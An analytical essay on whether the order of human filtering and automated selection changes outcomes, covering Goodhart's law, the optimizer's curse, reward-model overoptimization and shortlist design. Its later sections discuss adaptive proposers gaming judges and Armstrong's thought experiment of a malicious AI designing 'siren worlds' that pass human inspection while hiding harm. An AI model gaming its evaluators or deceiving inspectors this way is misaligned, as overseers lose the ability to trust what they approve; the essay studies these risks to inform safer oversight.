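# Does the order of human filtering and automated selection change what gets optimized?

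## The two pipelines and the terms for comparing them

Many organisations choose among a large number of candidates in stages, with people judging at one stage and software at another. Advertisers choose among drafts this way, employers among applicants, and AI developers among model outputs. Either people or software can go first, and the order may change what the winning candidate is good at and how easily a candidate can win because of flaws in a score.

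Suppose a shop has a hundred drafts of an advertisement and can run only one. In a human-first pipeline, the marketing staff read all hundred and shortlist ten. A program that predicts click-through rate (the share of viewers who click) then selects the draft with the highest prediction from those ten. In a human-last pipeline, the program scores all hundred, and the staff pick the draft they like best from the ten with the highest predictions. Both pipelines use the same staff and the same program, and both cut the drafts from a hundred to ten and then to one.

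The winner can still differ. Suppose exactly two drafts appear in both the staff's top ten and the program's. The staff rank draft A fourth and draft B ninth, while the program ranks A ninth and B third. If the staff go first, B wins because it is the program's highest-ranked draft among the ten the staff pass on. If the program goes first, A wins because it is the staff's highest-ranked draft among the program's ten. The last judge therefore decides among the drafts that both rate highly. If the two judges' rankings are unrelated, there is about a one-in-three chance that no draft appears on both lists. In that case, the human-first pipeline ends with an ad that the program ranked eleventh or worse, and the human-last pipeline ends with one that the staff ranked eleventh or worse.

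Real pipelines are often messier. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Text Generation tool, in which an advertiser types in an ad, a language model suggests variations, and the advertiser may select up to five to run. This is close to human-last, but the advertiser can also edit or ignore the suggestions. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta system, in which a predictive model ranks machine-written drafts, people review the resulting slate, and a live experiment on users determines the winner.

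### True value, human score and proxy

The *true value* of a candidate is how good it is by the standard the designers care about. For the shop, that might be the extra sales an ad would bring. Nobody can observe this beforehand, so the shop uses a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for true value, such as the predicted click-through rate. The *optimizer* is the automated part of the pipeline, which picks, ranks or generates candidates to score high on the proxy. One proxy can stand in for another. Here, the predicted rate stands in for actual clicks, which stand in for sales. Lee and colleagues reported engagement but not purchases, which are noisier for each ad and arrive later.

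The *human score*, the rating or ranking people give, is also a stand-in. In *Marketers' intuitions about the sales effectiveness of advertisements*, Hartnett, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) asked marketers around the world which television ads had sold more. The marketers did no better than chance, though those with experience of the product category did slightly better. People may well be better at other judgements, such as whether an ad is misleading. But a marketer's judgement is weak evidence about sales, which the shop most wants to know about.

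It helps to separate two ways in which a judge goes wrong. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models a judge $i$ who assesses a candidate with a true chance of success $q$ and visible features $x$:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\hat q_i)=\operatorname{logit}(q)+\beta_i^{\top}x+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\hat q_i$ is the judge's estimate, and the logit puts probabilities on a log-odds scale. The term $\varepsilon_i$ is noise, which varies each time. The term $\beta_i^{\top}x$ is bias, which the judge adds every time a candidate has those features. Human scores are very noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people had given the same content ratings that spanned the entire scale. Averaging over more judges removes noise but does much less to remove a bias that the judges share. In Arbuzov's model, twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about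 as well as 1.1 independent judges would.

Bias is also the part that a candidate can exploit, because it is predictable. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators of chatbot answers tended to treat density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. Anyone who noticed this could raise their scores by adding references. *Proxy gaming*, which means scoring high on a proxy through its errors rather than through true value, therefore works on human scores as well as automated ones. A human stage adds a second set of errors to the pipeline, and whether that helps depends largely on whether people make the same errors as the program.

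### Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a pattern in past data is likely to break down once policymakers use it to steer the economy. *Goodhart's law* usually refers to a looser version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the collapse can happen. In the *regressional* case, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise. In the *extremal* case, very high scores occur where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a click predictor trained on ordinary ads may predict very poorly for a draft that promises four discounts in one line. In the *causal* case, someone intervenes on the measure and breaks its link to the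 goal, as when a teacher changes grades without students learning any more. In the *adversarial* case, another agent with its own goals acts knowing which metric the selector will use.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning the rare, large errors, and that long tails favour harm. The harmful case, in which true value falls while the proxy score still rises, is called *overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

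The regressional case can arise without a bad actor or a bad design. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example from decision analysis with three options that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one without bias, with errors that have a standard deviation of one, and chooses the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With ten options, the expected disappointment is 1.54. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to belong to an option whose error happened to be favourable, and more options mean more chances of a large favourable error.

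The result does not depend on the options being equal. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-step proof. Write $v$ for true values and $\tilde v$ for estimates. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\tilde v_{i^*}-v_{i^*}\;\ge\;\tilde v_{i^*}-v_{i'}\;\ge\;\tilde v_{i'}-v_{i'}$$

The left-hand step holds because no option has a higher true value than $i'$, and the right-hand step holds because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The last expression averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. So the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and usually higher.

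The curse is weaker when the options really differ in value. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 and the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, according to corrected figures from Smith and Winkler (2007). Errors that the options share also reduce the curse, because an error that raises every score equally does not change which option is picked.

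The highest-scoring candidate is still the best bet, but on average its score overestimates its quality. Arbuzov gives the expected overestimate for the best of $N$ candidates as $\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\,m_N$, where $V$ is the variance of the score's error, $\lambda$ is the share of the score's variance that reflects true quality, and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. When $\lambda$ is one half, half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is error.

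If the score predicts performance poorly enough, though, the top pick can be a bad one. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the predictive model's top-scoring draft finished 43rd of 50 with real users, below the average human-written ad, while the model had ranked the best-performing draft 19th. This is one pick from one experiment, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. The same arithmetic applies to the shop's staff, who on average overrate the draft they like best out of ten.

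### Threshold filters and relative selection

A *threshold filter* passes every candidate above a fixed bar, regardless of the other candidates. A rule against unproven health claims is an example, since whether an ad breaks the rule doesn't depend on the other ads. *Relative selection* keeps the best one or few of the candidates that reach it. Both stages of the shop's pipeline use relative selection.

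Two threshold filters give the same result in either order, because a candidate survives only if it meets both thresholds. *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (2026) makes this point about database filters that use AI to test each row: their order changes the resources a query uses but not which rows pass. With relative selection, a candidate's survival depends on its rivals, and the earlier stage determines who those rivals are, which is how drafts A and B could trade places.

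Order also matters in pipelines that mix the two types. If the shop applies its health-claims rule first, the program then picks the highest-scoring ad that the rule allows. If the program picks a single ad first, that ad may break the rule, leaving the shop with nothing to run.

Neither type is better in general. Arbuzov simulated a hundred candidates competing for ten places while the average quality of the pool drifted undetected. Keeping the top ten captured 0.96 of the quality a perfect selector would have obtained, however far the pool drifted. With a bar set in advance, that share fell from 0.85 to 0.64 as the drift grew, mostly because places went unfilled. But a rule that always keeps ten will do so even when the whole batch is bad. With human judges, the type of stage depends on the instructions: "send me anything we could run" sets a bar, and "send me your ten favourites" calls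 for a ranking.

### Fixed pools and adaptive proposers

The discussion so far has taken the hundred drafts as given. A *fixed pool* is a set of candidates produced without regard to the judge who will assess them. An *adaptive proposer* is a person or system trained, tuned or motivated to produce candidates that pass a particular judge. A copywriter who finished the drafts before the click predictor existed supplies a fixed pool, while one who can look up the predictor's scores and earns a bonus for every draft that scores well is an adaptive proposer.

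When the pool of candidates is fixed, a judge's errors fall on them by chance, but an adaptive proposer searches for candidates that exploit those errors. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) compares two ways of testing whether people speak French. The first is to ask passers-by to translate a phrase, and the second is to advertise a large prize for translating it, which also attracts people who look the phrase up. Passing is good evidence of speaking French in the first case and almost no evidence in the second, even though the test is the same.

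In Lee and colleagues' data, the change is gradual. They trained two ranking models on separate sets of past experiments, then used one to guide a language model as it rewrote ads and the other only to score the results. After one round of rewriting, the average score had risen by 0.317 on the guiding model and 0.355 on the independent one. After a second round, the gain rose to 0.330 on the guiding model but fell to 0.221 on the independent one. The rewriting had begun to fit quirks of the guiding model, and the team stopped at one round in the field.

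A source can be adaptive towards one judge and fixed towards another. Those rewrites had adapted to the guiding model, not to the people who would review the slate. If the team had then trained the language model on the reviewers' past approvals, it would have become adaptive towards them too. The optimizer's-curse formulas do not cover a source that adapts to a judge, since they assume that errors arise independently of any effort to find them. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and they warned against extrapolating from their results to models that could.

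Both distinctions, threshold against relative and fixed against adaptive, recur throughout the comparison of the two orders.

### Reward models and best-of-n

Much of the experimental evidence comes from language models, where the proxy is usually a *reward model*. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for responses that people are expected to prefer. Developers commonly train it on preference data, meaning records of which responses people chose over others.

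*Best-of-n* draws n responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest reward from a reward model (*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, 2026). The procedure leaves the language model unchanged (*RewardBench 2*, 2025), so it is relative selection from a fixed pool, provided nobody has already trained the language model against the same reward model. A larger n raises the chance of drawing a strong response. It also raises the chance of drawing one that exploits the reward model's errors (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

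### Four views of the order

One view holds that order matters less than how severely each judge narrows the field. It draws on work such as *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (Paranjape, Mandal and Sun, 2026), which orders independent pass/fail filters purely to reduce cost. A second view is that the machine should propose and people should choose. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) analyses this arrangement, with an algorithm selecting a few items and a person picking one of them. A third view is that people should set the options and the machine should choose among them, so that the optimizer can only pick something people have already accepted. On the last view, which MacDermott defends for tests of AI systems, what matters is that the check stays outside the optimization. Such a *held-out check*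 accepts or rejects finished candidates and never trains or steers their production.

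## The view that order matters less than how much each judge narrows

The case for ignoring order is strongest when both stages are threshold filters, because the same candidates survive in either order. For example, the shop's staff might reject every draft they score below 5, and the program every draft it scores below 6. The result holds for any number of filters, including filters that tend to reject the same drafts. But each verdict must depend on the draft alone, so the result can fail if the staff see the program's score before they judge, or if candidates adapt to the filters.

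The order of scoring doesn't matter if the shop adds the two scores and runs the draft with the highest total.

Something similar can hold for filters that work by chance. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) imagine a company that interviews 20 of 100 applicants and hires two. Ninety applicants belong to a majority group and ten to a minority, and both groups are equally qualified. The company wants to correct for a bias by selecting minority applicants at three times the majority's rate. It hires 0.5 minority applicants on average whether it does this when choosing whom to interview or when choosing whom to hire. The equivalence has a limit, though, because if the company interviews only one minority applicant, it can hire at most one.

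The information available at each stage also matters. In *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) modelled two-stage selection in which some facts about a candidate emerge only at the second stage. Requiring fairness at both stages generally reduced precision less when selectors learned the sensitive attribute, such as gender, at the first stage.

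### What order does to cost

Order still affects cost, because the second filter only has to examine what the first one passes. Suppose filter A costs $c_A$ per item and passes a share $p_A$, and likewise for B. Running A first costs $c_A+p_Ac_B$ per item on average, and running B first costs $c_B+p_Bc_A$. A little rearranging gives

$$c_A+p_Ac_B\le c_B+p_Bc_A\iff\frac{c_A}{1-p_A}\le\frac{c_B}{1-p_B}$$

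So the total cost is lower when the filter with the lower ratio of cost to rejection rate goes first. Paranjape and colleagues extend this rule to any number of filters, because any order that breaks it has a neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the cost. The proof assumes that filters are independent, meaning that B passes the same share of items whether or not A has already screened them.

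Suppose it costs the shop \$2 in staff time to read a draft and one cent to have the program score it, and the staff reject nine drafts in ten. Running the program first is then cheaper if it rejects more than about one draft in 220. Where people are expensive and software is cheap, cost alone usually favors a human-last pipeline, whichever order picks better ads.

The rule is much older than the 2026 proof. *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (2015) gives an equivalent formula for database queries and calls the problem solved when the costs and pass rates are known exactly. *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* traces the rule to a theorem by Krishnamurthy, Boral and Zaniolo, who built on work by Ibaraki and Kameda.

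People often order filters by rules simpler than the optimal one. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes a system for cleaning web text to train language models, puts fast filters first. In Paranjape and colleagues' 500 simulations, each with 50 random filters, putting the least resource-intensive filter first was consistently somewhat worse than the optimal rule. Putting the strictest filter first was erratic and occasionally very resource-intensive.

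Pass rates can also vary between items. *Larch* (2026) tested ways of ordering filters run by language models. On e-commerce data with eight to ten filters, two systems that relied on one average pass rate per filter used about 1.7 times the optimal number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes). A version of Larch that predicted pass rates for each item used less than 1.05 times the optimal number.

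### Six candidates

The argument so far covers threshold filters and combined scores. Most shortlists use relative selection, and there the order can matter a great deal. Consider six drafts:

| Draft | Human score | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| E | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| F | 2 | 9 | 2 |

With the bars from the start of the section, B, C and D survive in both orders. The summed score picks B, with 14 points. If one judge shortlists and the other picks, the winners are as follows:

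| Shortlist size | Human-first winner (true value) | Human-last winner (true value) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (8) | E (1) |
| 2 | B (8) | E (1) |
| 3 | C (5) | D (6) |
| 4 | D (6) | C (5) |
| 5 | E (1) | B (8) |
| 6 | E (1) | A (8) |

With a shortlist of two, the human-first pipeline runs an ad worth 8 and the human-last pipeline runs one worth 1. So the view is false if it means that order makes no difference when the shortlist size is fixed.

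The table supports a more careful version of this view. A human-last pipeline with a shortlist of five picks the same draft as a human-first pipeline with a shortlist of two, and the two pipelines also match for every other pair of shortlist sizes that adds up to seven. The match is exact here because the two judges rank the drafts in nearly opposite orders, and it would be less exact if they agreed more. In this example, the human score is a much better guide to true value than the proxy, so the shop does well whenever the staff do most of the narrowing, in either order.

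### Shortlist size as a division of influence

The first judge narrows $n$ candidates to $k$, and the second picks one of those $k$. The smaller $k$ is, the more of the choice is made by the first judge rather than the second.

One way to measure the split is to suppose that the two judges' scores are unrelated and normally distributed, and to ask how far above average the winner stands on each. For a pool of 100, the averages in standard deviations are:

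| Shortlist size | Lead on first judge's score | Lead on second judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.54 |
| 12 | 1.65 | 1.63 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.51 |

The judges have about equal influence when the shortlist has twelve drafts, far below the halfway point of fifty. A program that keeps half the drafts has done fairly little of the choosing.

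Institutions divided power this way long before software. *On the rule of k names* (Barberà and Coelho, 2004) studies procedures in which a committee lists $k$ candidates and one outsider appoints someone from the list. In parts of sixth-century Eastern Europe, the clergy and leading citizens chose three names, and the archbishop made one of them bishop. In the US civil service, examiners gave applicants numerical scores and a manager hired from the top three, which is close to a human-last pipeline.

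Barberà and Coelho also consider a proposer who draws up the shortlist strategically. In their example, the proposer ranks four candidates a, b, c, d, and the chooser ranks them c, b, a, d. If the list must have two names, the proposer submits a and d. The chooser likes d least, so a wins. If the list must have three names, the best the proposer can get is b.

The length of a shortlist is a poor measure of the chooser's power if the proposer wants a particular result. A strategic proposer can get a candidate chosen only by filling the other $k-1$ places with candidates the chooser likes less. The winner is therefore the proposer's favourite among the chooser's top $n-k+1$, the same candidate who would win if the chooser made a shortlist of that size and the proposer picked from it. For the shop, a program that knew the staff's tastes and padded its list of ten would in effect leave the staff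 able only to veto nine drafts, as if they had made a shortlist of 91 for the program to pick from. An ordinary click predictor doesn't pad its list, so the staff keep much more influence than that.

### Two equally good judges

Even under relative selection, order sometimes makes no difference to expected true value. Suppose the candidates are independent draws, each with a true value $v$, a human score $v+\varepsilon$ and a proxy score $v+\delta$, where the errors $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ come independently from the same distribution.

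Every possible pool of candidates has an equally probable mirror image, in which each candidate keeps its true value but the human's and the automated judge's errors are swapped. Each judge then gives the scores that the other gave in the original pool. So at the same shortlist size, the candidate that wins the original pool when the human goes first also wins the mirror pool when the human goes last. The two orders therefore give winners with the same average true value and the same chance of being very bad.

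Shortlist size still matters. Suppose true values and errors are normally distributed and each judge's score correlates at 0.5 with true value. If one judge does all the choosing from a pool of 100, the winner's expected true value is about 1.25 standard deviations above average. If one judge makes a shortlist and the other picks from it, that value is about 1.5 with a shortlist of ten and about 1.36 with a shortlist of fifty, whichever judge goes first.

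The winners do carry different errors. On average, the program overrates the human-last winner by as much as the staff overrate the human-first winner. This is clearest when all the drafts are equally good, because scores then differ only by error and the table of leads shows the average overestimates. In that case, with a shortlist of two, the program overrates the winner by 0.56 standard deviations in the human-first pipeline and by 2.33 in the human-last one. A shop that set its budget from the predicted click-through rate would be much more disappointed with the human-last pipeline, though the ads would be no worse.

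The assumption of equal errors is hard to meet. The marketers in Hartnett and colleagues' study did no better than chance at picking the ads that sold more, and a click predictor can badly misjudge unusual drafts in ways that people would notice. When one judge is more accurate than the other, swapping their order while keeping the shortlist size fixed changes the expected result, as it did with the six drafts.

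### Range restriction

The ten favourites the staff shortlist have similar human scores, and most of the remaining variation is in the proxy. Personnel psychologists call this narrowing of scores *range restriction*. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a narrower spread of scores in the sample studied than in the full applicant pool. A test predicts performance less well within such a sample.

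The effect can be large. If the same two judges each correlate at 0.5 with true value, then among the top tenth by human score, the standard deviation of that score falls to about 41% of its value in the whole pool, and its correlation with true value falls to about 0.23. The proxy's correlation falls only to about 0.46, twice that of the human score. Even if the shop picked from the shortlist by adding the two scores, the proxy would mostly determine the choice, because its scores vary more than twice as much there as the human scores do.

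This is a reason to have different judges at the two stages, whichever judges first. After the program has shortlisted, its scores for the remaining options are close together, so the staff's judgement is more useful.

Range restriction mainly affects the score used for selection. Sackett and colleagues argue that their field long overlooked this. Researchers had estimated large corrections from studies of applicants and applied them to studies of current employees, whom employers had almost never hired on the test in question. Partly for this reason, Sackett and colleagues estimate the correlation between general mental ability tests and job performance at 0.31, compared with an influential earlier estimate of 0.51. The second judge's scores in a pipeline likewise keep most of their range unless the two judges largely agree.

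A related problem affects language models that score other models' answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested one such judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking by its scores captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. The cause differs from range restriction, since much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. But as with range restriction, a judge's accuracy across a broad pool can greatly overstate its accuracy among the candidates it has to choose between.

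A second stage can even make the result worse. In *Dynamic screening*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2022) give the example of a government that can treat 5% of a population and wants to reach the people at highest risk. It can treat the top 5% on a somewhat noisy test, or it can give the top 10% a second test with 20% less error and treat the higher-scoring half. The two-stage process selects people with lower average risk. For the second test to have a larger group to select from, the government has to pass more people on the first, which lets in people at lower risk. Everyone who passes has a fairly similar risk, so even a more accurate test often ranks them wrongly.

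The result reverses when the government can treat most people, and many rounds of selection that each remove only a few people approach perfect selection. The harm also depends on the government discarding the first score. If it kept both scores, it could weigh them together or, at worst, ignore the second.

### Combining scores instead of cutting in stages

Animal breeders studied this choice in the 1940s. A breeder who wants hens that lay many large eggs can use one of three methods. In tandem selection, the breeder improves one trait for some generations and then the other. In independent culling, the breeder sets a minimum for each trait and rejects any bird that falls below either. In index selection, the breeder adds up the traits with suitable weights and keeps the birds with the highest totals.

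In 1942, Hazel and Lush compared index selection, culling and tandem selection, assuming that the traits were independent and had equal variance, heritability and economic weight. According to *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection* (Young, 1961), they found that index selection brought the most genetic gain per generation and tandem selection the least. Young relaxed those assumptions and found that index selection never did worse than culling, though sometimes it did no better.

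William Cochran gave a more general reason in 1951. If a selector has a fixed number of places and knows how the scores relate to true value, the best rule is to keep the candidates with the highest expected true value given all their scores, and culling in stages can at most match it.

The index's advantage over culling is often modest. With two equally important, uncorrelated traits, Young calculated that the index gained 18% more than culling when the breeder kept half the animals and 9% more when the breeder kept a twentieth. The advantage fell to about 5% when one trait mattered three times as much as the other. When the traits mattered equally, the advantage grew if animals good at one tended to be poor at the other, and it was 43% at a correlation of −0.5 with half the animals kept.

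Young's figures also show how a breeder who does cull should divide the narrowing between traits. To keep a tenth of the animals when two traits matter equally, the breeder should keep about 32% on each. If one trait matters twice as much, the breeder should keep 14% on that trait and 71% on the other. If it matters four times as much, the breeder should ignore the other trait. This is good evidence for the view that how much each judge narrows matters most. The analogy is imperfect, though, because each of the breeder's traits adds to an animal's worth, while the shop's two scores both estimate the same thing.

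The analogy is weakest where scores contain rare, large errors. Finney (1962), in *Genetic gains under three methods of selection*, generalized Young's formulas but still assumed that genetic values follow a multivariate normal distribution, which makes extreme values very rare. They may be more common in proxy scores. If draft E had a proxy score of 12 instead of 10, its total would be 15, and it would beat B despite a true value of 1. The staff's bar of 5 would still reject E, because a threshold filter, unlike an index with fixed weights, does not let a very high score on one measure make up for a poor score on another.

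The index also costs more, because both judges have to score every candidate. With the two equally accurate judges from before, adding their scores raises the winner's expected true value from about 1.5 to about 1.6 standard deviations above average. At the prices assumed earlier, using the index on a hundred drafts would cost the shop \$201, while having the program shortlist ten for the staff to read would cost \$21. A human-first pipeline would cost about \$200 for the same expected result as the program-first one.

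## The view that the machine should propose and people should choose

The shop's staff could not write down everything that makes an ad right for the shop, but they would notice a draft that echoed a rival's slogan, even if nobody had listed that as a fault. *Balancing Optimality and Diversity* (Li and Zhu, 2024) describes a real case from policing. Planners used software to draw patrol districts with balanced workloads, and decision-makers rejected some of the plans over highway access and neighbourhood integrity, which are very hard to put into a formula.

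Li and Zhu also argue that doctors, officials and courts have to review and endorse whatever an algorithm suggests, because they are accountable for the outcome. A short list makes that review manageable. In one districting project, the decision-makers asked for no more than five plans because they had no time for more. Short lists also help because most people find it easier to compare options than to state their preferences in advance.

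What should go on the list? Li and Zhu split an option's value to the person into $Y(a)$, which the program can score, and $U(a)$, which it can't. The program should then choose $m$ options to maximize the expected value of the best one:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le m}\big(Y(a_i)+U(a_i)\big)\Big]$$

The $m$ highest-scoring options may do badly by this standard. Suppose two drafts have the same score, and the unscored part of each has a standard deviation of one. If one draft is a light rewording of the other, so that the unscored parts correlate at 0.9, offering both instead of one raises the expected value of the winner by only 0.18, compared with 0.56 if the drafts are unrelated. The shop would gain by replacing the near-copy with an unrelated draft, even if the program scored that draft a full point lower.

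### The two-lists model

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* gives conditions under which a program and a person together find the best item more often than either alone. The program ranks $n$ items and shows the person its top $k$, and the person picks the one they rank highest. The program makes the choice when $k=1$, and the person does when $k=n$.

Both rankings contain errors. In the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, the probability of a ranking $\pi$ falls with the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order:

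$$P(\pi)\propto e^{-\phi\, d(\pi,\pi^*)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the true order, $d$ counts the misordered pairs, and a higher $\phi$ means a more accurate judge. The basic version assumes that the two judges err independently and that the person sees the list without the program's ordering. Only choosing the best item counts as a success.

Donahue and colleagues prove that if a program and a person are equally accurate and the program presents two items, the team finds the best item more often than either does alone. With three items in total and $\phi=1$, the program and the person each find the best item 66.5% of the time alone, and the team finds it 69.3% of the time.

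The gain comes from cases in which the program removes an item that would have misled the person. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 are numbered from best to worst, and the program ranks them 3, 1, 2 while the person ranks them 2, 1, 3. Working alone, neither would pick item 1. But the program drops item 2, and the person then chooses item 1 over item 3. The person can also spoil a correct answer. If the program ranks the items 1, 3, 2 and the person ranks them 2, 3, 1, the program drops item 2 and the person chooses item 3 over item 1.

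The proof matches every rescue with one spoiled answer by swapping item 1 with the item the program ranked first in the rescue. The swap removes exactly one misordered pair from the program's ranking and adds at least one to the person's. If the program and the person are equally accurate, each rescue is therefore at least as likely as its matching spoiled answer, and some rescues are more likely.

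This supports using two judges, but it doesn't yet favour putting people last, since two equally accurate judges do equally well in either order.

Order starts to matter when one judge is better. With one judge's accuracy at 1.3 and the other's at 1, the better judge alone finds the best item 74.2% of the time. The team succeeds 74.3% of the time if the better judge chooses from the weaker judge's two items, but only 71.4% if the better judge proposes and the weaker one chooses. Once a proposer nearly always includes the best item, more accuracy in proposing adds little, while the chooser can still pick wrongly. So in this model, having a person choose last helps mainly when the person is the better judge. When the program is better by more than a small margin, the shop should let the program choose alone.

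Donahue and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations with ten items and a different kind of noise. It may not hold when scores are very noisy and the shortlist is small compared with the pool. In the earlier table of leads, the first judge has more influence when the shortlist has fewer than twelve of a hundred drafts. With a shortlist that small, the better judge should go first if both scores track true value only weakly.

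The result also reverses if the person anchors on the program's ranking. In the extreme case, the person takes the program's order as the truth and adds their own errors, so the team does worse than the program alone, however accurate the person is. In the three-item example, the team's success rate drops to 55.2%. With partial anchoring, simulated teams still gained if the anchoring was weak or the list was short. The risk of anchoring is a reason for the shop to shuffle the ten drafts and hide their predicted click-through rates.

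### A test with 1,600 players

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement in a wildfire-fighting game. On each turn, a player put out one burning square on a ten-by-ten map of a forest. An AI agent scored the burning squares, and the system let the player choose only among those that scored close to the best one. The player therefore had fewer choices when one square scored well above the rest and more when several scored about equally well.

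At the best setting of "close", players did about 30% better than players who could choose any burning square. They also did 2.3% better than the AI agent playing alone, although the agent was far better than unaided players. This result is more hopeful than the three-item model would suggest, since the players were the weaker judges and chose last, yet still improved on the agent's score.

The 2.3% may be slightly too high, because the researchers compared more than forty settings and reported the best range, a choice subject to the optimizer's curse. The game's score also measured exactly what players were supposed to achieve, so there was no imperfect proxy to exploit.

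### People who are unsure what they want

The two-lists model has one right answer for everyone, but film viewers have different favourites and sometimes misjudge what they will enjoy. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to cover both. In its example, Alice likes route 1 best, then 2, then 3, but confuses the first two a tenth of the time. If a map app offers her only routes 1 and 3, she always picks her favourite, even though the app's ranking differs from hers.

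If only the favourite has value, the ideal program ranks it first and the other items in the reverse of the person's true order. The favourite then tends to appear beside an item the person won't mistake for it. In the three-item example with equal accuracy, reversing the program's bottom two items raises the success rate from 69.3% to 74.0%.

Most disagreement between the program and the person is less useful. The program always does harm when it demotes the person's favourite or reorders items nearly as good as the favourite. People with very noisy judgement gain only when the program disagrees with them about the items they value least.

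One program usually has to serve many people, and maximizing their total benefit can conflict with making sure that each of them benefits. Song and colleagues show that a program with no randomness can achieve the highest total benefit but may leave a minority worse off than if they had chosen alone. Some randomness can help, because people who love an unusual item will usually pick it when it appears, and most others will ignore it. In the worst case in one set of simulations, requiring that everyone benefit lowered the average benefit from 0.989 to 0.954.

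They also built three-item menus from about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, adding simulated errors to the choices. Beyond a certain point, the better people knew their own tastes, the fewer of them any single menu helped. They assumed that everyone is equally picky and that the designers know how tastes are distributed, so the exact figures matter less than this pattern.

Like the strategic proposer in Barberà and Coelho's work on shortlists, the ideal program here lists one candidate alongside others that the chooser likes less. Alice benefits because the app does this for *her* favourite, but an app paid to promote route 3 could offer it beside something worse.

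### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

The main objection to having people choose last is that the options most likely to pass inspection may be those that best exploit the inspector's weaknesses. Armstrong (2014) argues this with a thought experiment in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. A malicious, superintelligent AI can act only by designing possible future worlds, which people inspect and then approve or reject. The inspectors can apply their values, ask follow-up questions and use tricks for uncovering problems. But a world contains far more detail than any inspection can cover, so the AI can design what Armstrong calls a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering where nobody will look.

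Even without the malicious AI, an unrestricted search through all possible worlds will come across siren worlds if they are possible. Armstrong accepts that they may be rarer than truly good worlds, since they need both the suffering and the means to conceal it. The larger worry is what he calls marketing worlds, which may have no hidden evil but are built entirely to impress the inspector. People in a marketing world might constantly announce their happiness in case somebody was watching, which people in a good world wouldn't do, and a search that ranks worlds by how well they pass inspection would put the marketing world higher.

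Armstrong thinks adding more inspections doesn't solve the problem. With a summary score, an automated check and a brief human look, the search will find worlds that score well, pass the check and look good to the human.

Some invented figures show how the risk of running a bad ad depends on how many drafts are searched. Suppose one draft in a million is bad but would get the highest rating the staff ever give. If the shop could have the staff rate every draft and then ran the top-rated one, the chance of running a bad ad would be 0.1% with a thousand drafts, 63% with a million and nearly 100% with ten million. Adding a check that catches 999 in every thousand of the bad drafts would cut the risk with ten million drafts to about 1%, but with ten billion drafts a bad ad would again be nearly certain. Extra stages reduce the risk for a search of a given size, but a large enough search cancels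 that reduction.

Armstrong's remedies all limit the search:

- **Choose at random among acceptable options.** In the example, the risk stays near one in 10,000 however large the pool is, because good drafts outnumber deceptive ones by that much. The shop gives up the chance to pick the best of the good drafts. (Quantilizers, covered in the next section, are a more formal version of this idea.)
- **Take the first acceptable option.** A reader suggested this to Armstrong. It carries the same risk in the example and saves the shop from reading the rest.
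- **Search a small set.** A thousand random worlds would be unlikely to include a marketing world, but also unlikely to include a good one. Armstrong suggests taking 25 important yes-or-no decisions instead, which give $2^{25}$, or about 33.6 million, possible outcomes. Because the decisions matter, some outcome is likely to be acceptable.

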